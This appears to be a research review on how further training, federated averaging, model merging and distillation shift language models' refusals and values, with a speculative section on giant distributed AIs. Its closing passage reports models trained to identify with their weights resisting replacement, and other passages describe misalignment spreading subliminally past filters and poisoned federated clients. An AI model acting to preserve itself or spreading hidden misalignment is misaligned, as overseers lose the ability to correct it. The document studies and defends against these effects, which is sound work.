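Selecting examples worked best on all three models, but it didn't fully preserve refusals. LLaMA-3.1's average of 18.3% had a standard deviation of 17.3 points. Bach and colleagues attribute this spread mainly to differences between stages, so the model was probably much less safe after some tasks than after others. They write that EWC made LLaMA-3.1 less safe on AdvBench, but their table shows a slight improvement. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, EWC did worse than no protection (31.0% against 27.8%), while selection reduced the rate to 5.0%.

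TruthfulQA scores changed less. They were between 37.8% and 39.7% without protection and between 41.5% and 42.8% with selection.

Part of the gain may come from changing the model less. Keeping the smallest gradients gave even lower attack rates, between 3.0% and 13.3%, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Bach and colleagues reject this explanation because limiting the length of every gradient lowered Qwen2.5's attack rate only to 31.2%. This test is weak because they trained with AdamW, which rescales its steps and so largely cancels a uniform shrinking of the gradients.

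The order of tasks seems to matter too. With random examples, LLaMA-3.1's attack rate was 31.9% in the original order but 7.8% when medical questions came before arithmetic. With selected examples, the rates were 18.3% and 1.0%. Two copies that learned the same four tasks could differ considerably in how often they refuse. However, the results for the original order varied widely, and those for the other order have no measure of spread, so chance may account for part of the difference.

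### Measured and assumed drift

Most of this evidence concerns refusals. Bach and colleagues tracked refusals and truthfulness through four tasks, but not the models' stated preferences. Wang and colleagues did ask about opinions and power-seeking, but they tracked the answers only through the bad training and the harmless training that reversed its effects. Their results show that such dispositions can change quickly in both directions, but not how they would develop over dozens of ordinary training jobs.

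Some changes in values are deliberate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the term "continual alignment" for training that adapts a model to changing preferences and safety constraints in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models. They note that such methods must reweight competing preferences instead of preserving every old one. The usual forgetting score would count these intended updates as losses.

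A simulation can project alignment drift over hundreds of tasks, but if the drift rate is chosen rather than measured, the result only reflects that choice. Suppose each task lowers every copy's refusal rate by $c$ points and adds an independent random change with a standard deviation of $s$ points. After $T$ tasks, each copy has lost about $cT$ points, and the typical gap between two copies is $s\sqrt{2T}$. With $c=2$, $s=1$ and 25 tasks, every copy has lost about 50 points, but two copies typically differ by only 7. With $c=0$ and $s=5$, the average doesn't change, but the typical gap is 35 points. Whether the model predicts shared decline or divergence therefore depends on $c$ and $s$, which have to be measured.

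The measurements don't support a fixed rate. Attacks on LLaMA-2 succeeded 66.0% of the time after it was trained on harmless arithmetic examples, but 6.2% of the time after it was trained on the same number of harmless film reviews. To estimate $c$ and $s$ for a real system, researchers would need to train several copies on different sequences of its actual jobs and repeat the same refusal, honesty and preference tests after each job.

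## What averaging and merging do to trained values

If further training weakens refusals in some replicas but not in others, averaging might restore the values they all started with. Suppose three replicas each score a cautious action, such as asking the user before deleting files, and take it if the score is positive. Two replicas score it +2 and the third scores it −5. If the score is a linear function of the weights, averaging the weights also averages the scores:

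$$\tfrac13(2+2-5)=-\tfrac13$$

Averaging removes the cautious behavior of asking from the merged model, although two of the three replicas retain it. Using the median score of +2 instead would preserve it. An average depends on how far each replica has moved and on how many have moved, so one large change can outweigh two small ones.

Real networks can behave less regularly than this, because their outputs are not linear in their weights. Suppose the score is the product of two weights. Replicas with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both score +2. If a third replica has weights (−5, 1), it scores −5, and the average of all three models scores −0.9. If the third replica instead has weights (5, −1), it still scores −5, but the average scores +1.8. The replicas behave identically in both cases, yet one merged model is cautious and the other is not. Merging can also remove a value that every replica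 has. Weights of (2, 1) and (−1, −2) both score +2, but their average scores −¼.

Song and Zheng describe work by Lubana and colleagues, which found that models relying on different features are hard to connect by a straight low-loss path. Two replicas that refuse the same request but rely on different features to do so may therefore merge badly.

Taking the median of each weight is also different from taking the median of the scores. If a linear score adds two weights, replicas with weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0) score 3, 3 and 0. The median score is 3, but the median of each weight is 0, so the resulting model scores 0.

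### Federated training on unsuitable data

Clients can hold harmful text without malicious intent, for example in private chats or vulnerable code that a programmer is debugging. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this with ten clients and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that already refused most harmful requests. In each of 100 rounds, two clients trained the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. About 40% of the 16,000 prompts were harmful, and compliant answers to these were marked as preferred.

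As a defence, each client ran a small classifier with 25 million parameters over its own data. When the classifier flagged a prompt, the client marked a standard refusal as the preferred answer and the harmful answer as the rejected one. The table gives the share of requests that the model fulfilled. The last two columns come from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Unsafe requests (XSTest) | Harmless requests (XSTest) |
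|---|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 10.8% | 24.0% | 92.8% |
| After training on the mixed data | 30.8% | 44.0% | 97.2% |
| After training with replaced answers | 14.0% | 25.0% | 94.4% |

The defence restored most refusals without making the model overcautious, but it recovered less of the lost truthfulness. The TruthfulQA score was 45.8% after federated training on harmless data alone and 33.9% after training on the mixed data, and replacing the answers raised it only to 38.9%.

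Discarding the flagged examples instead of replacing their answers with refusals left attack success on AdvBench at 25.6%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of refusals to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the model without safety training became about as safe when trained on harmless data alone as when trained on data with replaced answers. The classifier may also have missed some harmful examples, whose effect was offset by the refusals when answers were replaced.

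The experiment doesn't show that averaging caused the damage, because it has no comparison model trained centrally on the same mixture. Central training on data that rewards harmful answers would probably weaken refusals too. The 40% share is also high, and part of the harmful data came from reversing human preference labels, which contradicts the earlier safety training more directly than private chats usually would.

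A server can also screen the clients' updates without seeing their data. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognize harmful training from changes in a model's first-layer adapter weights. The server then gives suspicious updates less weight in the average. In their test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, three of the ten clients trained on harmful answers, and three clients chosen at random took part in each round. Higher scores mean safer answers.

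| Clients and averaging method | Pattern-matching score | Judge model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless clients only, plain average | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| 30% harmful clients, plain average | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| 30% harmful clients, trimmed mean | 51.5 | 11.4 |
| 30% harmful clients, screened updates | 91.9 | 77.1 |

The trimmed mean drops the extreme values of each weight before averaging. With three clients, dropping the highest and lowest values would leave the median, which preserved caution in the linear example but evidently didn't here. One reason is that harmful clients form a majority in about 18% of rounds. Another is that an update can be harmful without having an extreme value for any single weight. Tao and colleagues note that robust averaging methods assume harmless updates lie close together, which may not be true of language-model adapters.

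Screening worked because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless updates. The classifier must be retrained for each base model, and the method assumes that clients' adapters start from the same random seed as the training examples. The best version also has every client train a second adapter just for detection, which doubles memory use. Versions that use less memory scored 84 to 89 on Llama, but only about 70 on Qwen2.5 with the same data.

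### What a merged model inherits

Merging separately trained language models raises the same problem, even without repeated rounds. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with specialist skills. Their remedy treats safety as another skill to preserve. They generate examples of safe behaviour and of each specialist subject, then choose the merging proportions that work best on both.

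Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, cite Hammoud and colleagues as showing that safe models can merge into a misaligned one. Hammoud and colleagues' abstract claims only that merging spreads misalignment. The product example shows that safe models can in principle produce a misaligned one, but when one of the merged models is harmful, that is a simpler explanation for the misalignment.

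Merging can also spread caution too widely. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merging a model trained to refuse with a model trained to recognize harmful requests. It reports that, across four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81–85% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), but their accuracy on CARES, a medical safety benchmark, fell to at most 12.9%. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so directly opposed changes can't explain the loss. The refusal training had made larger changes throughout the network, and these dominated the merge. The arithmetic is the same as with the three replicas, except that the larger change is now toward caution. Such a model would look safe on a test that counted only refusals, although it had lost most of its ability to tell which requests are harmful.

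*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) likewise found that existing merging methods didn't resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Other studies use merging to restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averages a fine-tuned model with the safe model it came from. This reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task, without additional safety data. If a model's refusal score is linear in its weights, and the original model scores +2 while the fine-tuned one scores −1, their average scores +½ and refuses again.

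*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* instead adds a safety vector, a task vector for safe behaviour, to the fine-tuned model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, 2025) combines such a vector with one from a model specialised in a subject. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, 2025) changes only some layers. According to Roy and colleagues, it reverts the layers whose updates point in a different direction from those of a safe reference model, and it reduced harmful outputs from Llama 2 and Qwen models with almost no loss of skill.

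These results are compatible with Hammoud and colleagues' because the added model is safe. Adding an unsafe model in the same way weakens safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) averaged instruction-tuned models with the pretrained models they were built from, which had no safety training, to reduce overconfidence. Instruction tuning had raised the average gap between a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's confidence and its accuracy from 2 to 53 percentage points. Averaging reversed part of this increase, and the best mixture was over 4 points more accurate on a knowledge test than the instruction-tuned model. But toxicity rose as the pretrained model's share of the mixture grew.

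Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same, so that test alone would have shown no effect on safety. Hu and colleagues also report that no mixture was less safe than the pretrained model, but that is a weak standard for a model that users expect to refuse harmful requests.

### Limiting changes that affect safety

Roy and colleagues' method, AlignMerge, starts from a safe instruction-tuned model with weights $\theta_0$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that combines the specialists' changes $\Delta_k$ without disturbing safety. It minimizes

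$$\sum_k\lambda_k\|\delta-\Delta_k\|_G^2+\lambda_{\text{align}}\|P_A\delta\|_{F_A}^2+\lambda_{\text{bud}}\big[\max(0,\,A_{\min}-A(\theta_0+\delta))\big]^2$$

The first term keeps the merged model close to the specialists, and $G$ gives more weight to directions in which the model's outputs are sensitive. In the second term, $P_A$ picks out the part of the change in directions important for safety, and $F_A$ penalizes change more heavily in the more sensitive of those directions. The last term applies only if the alignment score $A$ falls below a chosen minimum.

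Suppose one specialist has changed two weights by 1 each. Both matter equally to its task, but the first also affects safety, where the penalty for changing it is nine times as large as the task penalty. Without the last term, the best change to the first weight is 0.1, which minimizes $(\delta_1-1)^2+9\delta_1^2$. The second weight keeps its full change of 1. If the specialist's skill depends on the first weight, the merged model loses most of that skill.

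Roy and colleagues report that, in tests on five model families, their merged models were better aligned than those produced by other merging methods and matched or exceeded the best specialist's skills. Removing the second term let the model move much further in the safety directions, and removing the last term let its alignment score fall below the minimum.

Some of this improvement is expected because the method optimizes the same alignment score $A$ that the tests report. This score measures how clearly the model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe cases. Lower toxicity and better ratings from a judge model are more independent evidence. The method also treats the starting model's values as correct, so it would counteract a deliberate change of policy as much as an accidental one.

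### Honesty and harmlessness

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) merged models trained for different values. They started from instruction-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They trained five versions of each, one for helpfulness, one for honesty, one for harmlessness and two for combinations of these, then merged the five. Their own merging method, RESM, reduces the influence of noisy changes. Higher is better in every column, and the last column rewards a model for answering harmless requests that it might wrongly refuse.

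| Model | Honesty | Safety (Salad-Bench) | Harmless requests (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Trained for honesty | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| Plain average of five | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| RESM | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral, original | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Trained for honesty | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
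| Plain average of five | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| RESM | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other, but their results are weak evidence that the two conflict as values. Honesty training lowered their harmlessness score, which averages two measures, only because the models refused more harmless requests. Safety rose in both model families. Harmlessness training did reduce honesty on Mistral, but the honesty test measures whether a model invents facts, not whether it would deceive someone.

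Plain averaging helped Llama more than Mistral. The merged Mistral model scored 60.6 on honesty, close to the five versions' mean of 59.3 and below the original model's score. The merged Llama model scored higher on honesty than any version. Across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the average relative gain was 7.4% on Llama and 0.04% on Mistral.

RESM gained 15.0% and 3.4%, compared with 10.2% and 1.5% for the best single model trained on mixed data. More than three quarters of its gain on Llama came from harmlessness, which improved only because the model refused fewer harmless requests; its safety score fell slightly. A developer worried mainly about harmful answers would have preferred the plain average or even the original model.

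*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, reached a similar overall conclusion for several languages. It found that merging generally balanced safety and performance better than mixing the data, although some merging methods brought no improvement.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When replicas synchronize by distillation, values can pass between them even if the outputs they train on don't concern values. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on these numbers also came to prefer owls. Other apparently harmless data transmitted misalignment, which suggests that a replica with emergent misalignment could pass it on even if a filter removed every objectionable answer.

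*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al.) reports that the effect occurred only when both models had the same base model. It also reports a similar result in small networks that recognize handwritten digits. A student network was trained on random noise to match extra teacher outputs that stood for no digit, and it learned to classify over half the test digits correctly. This failed when the student and teacher had different initial weights.

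A short calculation shows why a common origin matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change $\Delta$, and let $J(x)$ contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at that starting point. On input $x$, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference, its weights change by

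$$s=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^TJ(x)\Delta\big],\qquad \Delta^Ts=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\Delta\|^2\ge0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The argument requires a common starting point, because without one $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between the models.

The theorem gives only the direction in which the student moves, so it doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to acquire a particular trait. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where a prompt had changed the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. Replicas fit the theorem better because they start from the same weights and then move apart through training.

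Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. They have found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adapters, at least in open-weight models, and notes that the student inherits the trait only sometimes. This explanation is harder to test on OpenAI's models because the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. If the paper is right, distillation that updates all of a model's weights may transmit much less of the trait.

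The effect could work in either direction among replicas with a common origin. Ordinary outputs from replicas that have kept their refusals might help restore refusals in a replica that has lost them, or a single altered replica might spread its trait to the others. Cloud and colleagues' experiments had one teacher and one student, so they don't show which would happen when many replicas train on each other's averaged outputs. In the three-replica example, distilling from the average score would give −⅓, the same as averaging the weights.

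### Errors and real disagreements

Averaging can cancel errors that are independent between replicas, as in the linear model with noisy data, but it doesn't shrink an error that all replicas share. If training on arithmetic has lowered every replica's refusal rate by 50 points, there is no reason to expect averaging to restore it, and the drop may go unnoticed because the replicas agree. Merging with the original safe model can help because that model doesn't share the error.

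Averaging is a poor way to settle a difference in preferences. Suppose a hospital wants its assistant to discuss dangerous drug doses with staff, while a school wants its assistant to refuse. On a linear scale where positive scores mean refusal, the hospital's replica scores −4 and the school's +4. Equal averaging gives 0, which favors neither policy. If the hospital has 900 examples and the school 100, averaging in proportion to data gives −3.2, and the school's assistant will discuss the doses. The hospital's policy prevails because it has more data, but that is no reason for the school to accept it. A median would ignore a minority's wishes altogether, and an update screen trained on the school's idea of harm would classify the hospital's replica as faulty.

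A developer can't distinguish an error from a preference by measuring the weights, because either may appear as one replica far from the rest. The developer has to compare the behaviour with a standard outside the replicas, such as a written policy or the wishes of the people each replica serves. Suppose a hospital's replica used to refuse to discuss doses but now discusses them. Restoring the refusal would correct an error if the change was only a side effect of training on billing records, but it would overrule the hospital if the hospital had asked for the change.

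Rewarded Soup, one of the methods Yang and colleagues compare, makes such choices explicit by training one model per objective and combining the models in proportions that a person can adjust. Each set of proportions still produces a single compromise, so the hospital and the school would need different proportions.

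## Whether parts of a very large AI would resemble federated clients

Federated clients drift because each keeps learning from its own data and rarely exchanges results with the others. Some writers expect the parts of a future AI to drift in the same way if it is so large that signals take a long time to cross it. Their argument predates federated learning and started from the speed of light rather than from training.

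### The divergence claim

In September 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for speculation about future technology, discussed defences against self-replicating nanomachines. Hal Finney suggested that a "super-mind" might give its sub-parts some autonomy, and that the parts might then disagree about how to divide resources. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Bishop (1997) considered a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical planet-sized computer, whose centre of consciousness is spread over a volume of space. While a signal travels between two points, the mind at each point keeps changing. Bishop argued that if the delay is long enough, one centre may develop "a will and outlook too different" from the other's for them to count as one superintelligence. He thought this would make a single planet-wide mind very complicated, one spanning the Solar System very unlikely and one spanning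 several stars impossible.

Hughes (1997), replying in the same thread, agreed with Bishop, but on economic grounds. He compared a single giant mind to Soviet central planning and expected a network of many smaller minds to produce more variety. This is a reason to build many minds, but it doesn't explain why one mind would split. He also imagined members of the network cutting and pasting parts of themselves into each other, which would tend to make them more alike.

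Clemmensen (1997) objected that a nerve pulse takes about as long to cross a human brain as light takes to cross a star. This is far off for an ordinary star, since a fast nerve signal crosses the brain in about a millisecond and light takes 4.6 seconds to cross the Sun. The comparison does work for a star compressed to the density of a neutron star, which Clemmensen also proposed. He also objected that, if the "society of mind" theory is right, a human mind already consists of many interacting parts, and people still call it one intelligence.

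Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measured the problem by the number of processing cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system:

$$S=\frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed}\times\text{cycle time}}$$

$S$ is about 1 for a human brain 0.1 metres across, with signals travelling at 100 metres per second and a cycle time of one millisecond. It would be about 470 for a computer the size of Jupiter with the same cycle time. But a person acts as a whole only over some hundreds of milliseconds, so Sandberg estimated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres before delay slowed it down. He conjectured that larger minds could stay unified by working in layers, with fast local modules doing most of the processing and slower, higher levels regulating them. His later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*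 again describes subsystems that synchronize internally and communicate with each other on slower timescales. On the same list, den Otter (1998) suggested keeping the "essential self" in a small part of the machine and using the rest for backup or unconscious work, which would leave little room for distant selves to diverge.

Later versions of the claim also assume faster thinking. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an essay from H+ magazine, describes hypothetical minds running a million times faster than ours. It says a message to the far side of Earth's orbit and back would seem to them to take 2,169 years, which it calls too long for "a single polity". The correct figure is about 63 years, because light makes that round trip in about 33 minutes. *Upload/Download*, a message to the Extropy list in January 2024, repeats the 2,169-year figure. The essay's estimate of 20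 million years for a round trip to a spacecraft ten light-years away is correct.

Some people who make this argument draw an analogy to the history of languages. When news took months to cross a continent, new words and ideas arose locally faster than they could spread, and dialects became separate languages. The analogy depends on a mind changing as fast as it thinks. That is roughly true of people, but a language model can produce text for a year without its weights changing.

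### Light delay and local steps

Client drift depends on how many learning steps a part takes before it receives updates from the others. The table gives the number of steps during a one-way light delay at two assumed rates of learning.

| Distance | Light delay | At 1 step per second | At 1,000 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across Jupiter | 0.47 seconds | less than 1 | 470 |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 1.3 | 1,300 |
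| Sun to Earth | 8.3 minutes | 500 | 500,000 |
| Sun to Neptune | 4.2 hours | 15,000 | 15 million |
| Sun to nearest star | 4.2 years | 130 million | 130 billion |

DiLoCo's replicas can train for 500 steps or more without synchronizing, with little loss of quality. At one step per second, 500 steps take about as long as light takes to travel from the Sun to Earth. At 1,000 steps per second, they take about as long as light takes to cross Jupiter. So at either rate, a planet-sized machine could synchronize within intervals that already work in practice. Delays between stars are far longer than any researchers have tested.

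The comparison with DiLoCo understates drift in a very large AI in one respect. DiLoCo's replicas normally receive a fresh average and restart from it. A part that trains for 500 steps, sends off its results and trains for another 500 while they travel has taken 1,000 steps alone by the time it receives the others' results. Experiments with overlapping communication have mostly involved much shorter delays, so a system that tolerates a 500-step interval may not tolerate updates that are 500 steps old. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much a model changes, because a step's effect depends on the learning rate, the batch and how well trained the model already is. The DiLoCo experiments didn't test conflicting data.

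In another respect, the comparison overstates how far the parts would diverge. Delay makes messages older when they arrive, but it doesn't limit how often the parts can send them. If the parts send updates continuously and adopt what they receive, each lacks only what the others have learned during the delay. Their differences can then level off instead of growing indefinitely. Bishop's conclusion follows only if the parts change enough within one delay to develop different outlooks, or if they fail to adopt each other's changes, and he gave no estimate of either.

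Designers could also slow the learning down. A machine might think at full speed everywhere but update its shared weights only once an hour, so that even a signal to Neptune would take only about four update intervals to arrive. This fits Sandberg's layers, with fast thinking at the bottom and slow learning at the top, although he was writing about processing in general, not training.

Bandwidth may become a problem long before the speed of light does. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it would take 53 minutes at 5 gigabits per second, the fastest link that Google DeepMind reported using between American regions. A part running at 1,000 steps per second would take 3.2 million steps in that time. Sending the whole model in the time light needs to cross Jupiter would require 34 terabits per second, or about 6,800 such links. Compressing updates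 to four bits per parameter would cut the required bandwidth by a factor of four. Sandberg quotes an old saying among network engineers that money can cure bandwidth problems, while the speed of light is fixed. Delay therefore sets the final limit, but link capacity would probably determine how often the parts of a real system synchronized.

### Whether deployed systems keep learning

Client drift requires local steps, and the leading AI systems apparently take none while people use them. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), developers freeze a frontier model's weights before deployment. Chatbots remember users by looking up notes in a separate database. A company serving millions of users runs many copies of the same weights, and those copies stay identical no matter how long they run or how much their conversations differ.

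Developers have reasons to keep a model's weights static. A model that learned from every conversation could forget what it learned earlier, and malicious users could teach it to behave badly. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart adds that static weights help build trust, since what worked yesterday should work today. A continually learning model could behave differently for different users, which he considers a problem for security and consistency.

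Reports from later in 2026 also suggest that deployed models learn little from use. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that AI companies throw away what their models could learn in use. He says that 30 to 50% of a company's computing power goes to running models for users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve them. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder with a feature called Active Memory. Mobile Computing Today's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the feature as retaining information across conversations and retrieving it for later tasks. This sounds like stored notes, but the description doesn't specify the mechanism. These sources don't cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model in early December according to the newsletter *AI #197*, so the claim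 that its weights are frozen is an inference from general practice.

Researchers are working on models that change their own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its weights without ordinary training. In eight sessions under the main protocol, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. Google's Titans design is closer to continual learning, because it attaches a small memory module that updates its own weights when something unexpected happens, while the main model stays frozen. Many copies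 of such a system could drift apart, but only in their memory modules.

Separately tuned copies of leading models already exist. Google, for instance, lets customers adapt its Gemini models with low-rank adapters. Each customer's version differs from the others, as federated clients do after local training, but nobody averages the versions back into one model, and they stop changing when the tuning ends.

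Copies with identical weights can still act differently, because their instructions, notes and conversations differ. For example, two copies negotiating for opposite sides of a contract will argue for opposite terms, and swapping their instructions and notes would swap their behaviour. Research on averaging weights can't predict or repair this kind of difference.

### What distant parts would learn

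If a very large AI did update its weights in many places, the effect would depend on whether the parts' experiences conflicted. Most of what each part learned would probably be compatible with the rest. A part that studies storms on Jupiter and a part that runs a factory on Earth receive different inputs. Where the right answer depends on location, as with local time or gravity, the location can be included in the input.

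Delay also creates conflicts, but temporary ones. If a power station near Earth fails, a part of the AI near Neptune will keep treating it as available for four hours because its information is outdated. The disagreement should end when the news arrives.

Finney's example of parts that disagree about dividing resources is more serious. Suppose two parts must decide which of them should get the next megawatt of power. The right answer is different for each part if the designers reward each for its own output, but the same for both if they are rewarded for the output of the whole system. The conflict comes from the reward and would arise just as easily between two computers in the same room, though distance makes it harder to monitor and correct.

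Learning on the job could create similar conflicts much sooner. Patel wants models to pick up the unwritten knowledge of the organizations that use them. Much of this knowledge is compatible, since one model can learn two firms' filing systems if it knows which firm it is working for. But two firms may want opposite answers to the same customer's complaint, and competitors want the model to help them beat each other. Averaging can't reconcile competing employers' aims, though a shared model can still adapt to each employer's wishes.

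### Merging copies or sharing summaries

People who expect copies of an AI system to learn from millions of simultaneous jobs disagree about how the copies would pool what they learn. Some imagine that each copy would fine-tune itself on its own work and the developer would then merge them all. Sceptics reply that merging a million independently tuned models probably wouldn't work, and that it would be unnecessary.

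Existing experiments support the first part of this reply. Plain averaging of a million copies would keep only a millionth of anything that only one copy had learned. In Horoi and colleagues' tests, even 128 DiLoCo replicas with similar data and frequent averaging did much worse than synchronized training. Federated training on phones does show that large numbers of copies are manageable when they all learn one task and return often to a common model. Nobody appears to have shown that a million copies could each learn a different job for months and then merge successfully.

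Merging may be unnecessary if little of each copy's experience is worth putting into the weights. A copy that searches one part of a large set of possible solutions and finds nothing can report this in a sentence. The developer could collect such reports, fine-tune one model on the useful ones, perhaps every hour, and copy the result to every machine. All the copies would then have the same weights, and none would have trained alone. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes relying on long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation instead of weight updates for most practical purposes. It argues that updating weights at runtime usually causes catastrophic forgetting or else permits only very small changes.

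Summaries would also ease the bandwidth problem. A 1,000-word summary takes up about 6 kilobytes, roughly 300 million times less than a trillion-parameter model. A 5-gigabit link could carry a million of them in about ten seconds. Reading them would be harder, because they would total more than a billion tokens, while the longest context windows Transformer mentions hold one or two million. The system would have to summarize the summaries or train on them.

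Patel objects that such a store of text can't keep growing with every user and every job. He argues that people compress what they learn and that this compression helps them generalize. He also gives examples of skills that would be hard to write down, such as Lyndon Johnson's in politics. He acknowledges the rival view that long enough contexts might make weight updates unnecessary, since six months of work experience might eventually fit into one. But he doubts that what a model learned in one context would stay useful unless it went back into the weights.

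He may be right about that even if the copies don't train separately. They could send records of their work, including the mistakes and outcomes that a summary leaves out, and the developer could train one model on the pooled records. This would avoid client drift, though the shared model could still forget old tasks or spread one bad lesson to every copy. Pooling would fail where customers refused to let the records leave their computers, as many hospitals and banks would. The developer would then need federated learning, and client drift could return.

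## Whether parameter drift is evidence of goal drift

Client drift in a very large AI would give its parts different weights. For the parts to come into conflict, they would also have to pursue different outcomes. The argument that they would do so has four premises:

1. Parts that learn separately move apart in their weights.
2. The difference in weights shows in their behaviour.
3. The difference in behaviour extends to what the parts pursue.
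4. Synchronizing the parts would not remove the difference.

If each of the argument's four premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Research on federated learning mostly concerns weights and accuracy, so it supports the earlier premises much better than the later ones.

### What counts as a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, judge a language model's goals by its behavior and make no claims about its inner states. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals if this gives useful predictions. In their experiments, a model manages a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The two goals require different stocks, so the model's trades show which goal it follows.

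A goal is an outcome that a system keeps working toward by changing its methods when circumstances change. A skill is something the system can do, and a belief is something it expects to be true. A habit is a response that continues even when it no longer leads to the outcome.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a toy experiment to separate habits from goals. Tiny controllers steer a simulated body that looks for food. The controllers receive no reward, but those that keep the body near food last longer and leave more copies. After a population had learned to use its food sensor, Shkolnikov swapped the sensor's left and right signals. A controller that could no longer adapt followed its old rule and steered away from the food, so it had only a habit. A population that could still adapt found a new rule, so reaching food was more like a goal for the population. In another test, apparent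 steering toward food was a constant backward push that used no sensors.

The distinction between goals and beliefs can be written as a formula. Suppose part $i$ chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_o p_i(o\mid a)\,u_i(o)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability it assigns to outcome $o$ and $u_i$ is how much it values that outcome. Skills determine which actions are available, beliefs are in $p_i$, and goals are in $u_i$. Goal divergence requires differences in $u_i$ that lead the parts to work toward incompatible outcomes.

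Parts with the same goals can still act differently if they have different information. Suppose two parts must each decide whether to divert power from a cooling system, and both value the extra power at 1 and a breakdown at −10. Part A has recent sensor readings and estimates a 5% risk of a breakdown, so it values diverting the power at 0.5 and does it. Part B has older readings and estimates a 20% risk, so it values diverting the power at −1 and doesn't. B's decision alone doesn't show whether its goals differ from A's, because a part that estimated a 5% risk and valued a breakdown at −40 would also get −1. An engineer could find out by giving B the recent readings. If B then diverts the power, the parts differed only in their beliefs.

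A part can also keep its values while its skills change. A medical system that refers difficult operations to a specialist might learn to perform them itself while still working toward the patient's recovery. A model that has become worse at recognizing harmful requests may answer more of them but still refuse when the harm is obvious. Stating the harm explicitly in the requests would test whether it still refuses.

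Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) faced a similar difficulty in *Inherited Goal Drift*, when they ran the trading simulation with newer models. Several models put new money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions were explicit and the models had managed the task in other settings. By the definition above, the models could also have kept the goal but failed to carry it out. In a related test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently once the instructions stated that the budget included existing holdings, so it had probably misunderstood the earlier instructions.

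The hardest case is a part that resists having its goals averaged away. It might expect averaging to destroy a skill that the whole system needs, in which case evidence that the skill would survive should end the resistance. But it might also identify with its current weights. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to regard themselves as their parameters together with their tools, access and memory. The training text states that changing the parameters would produce a different individual. These models approved of being replaced by an identical deployment 75–100% of the time and by an unrelated one at most 9% of the time, except for gpt-oss, which approved of an unrelated replacement 50% of the time.

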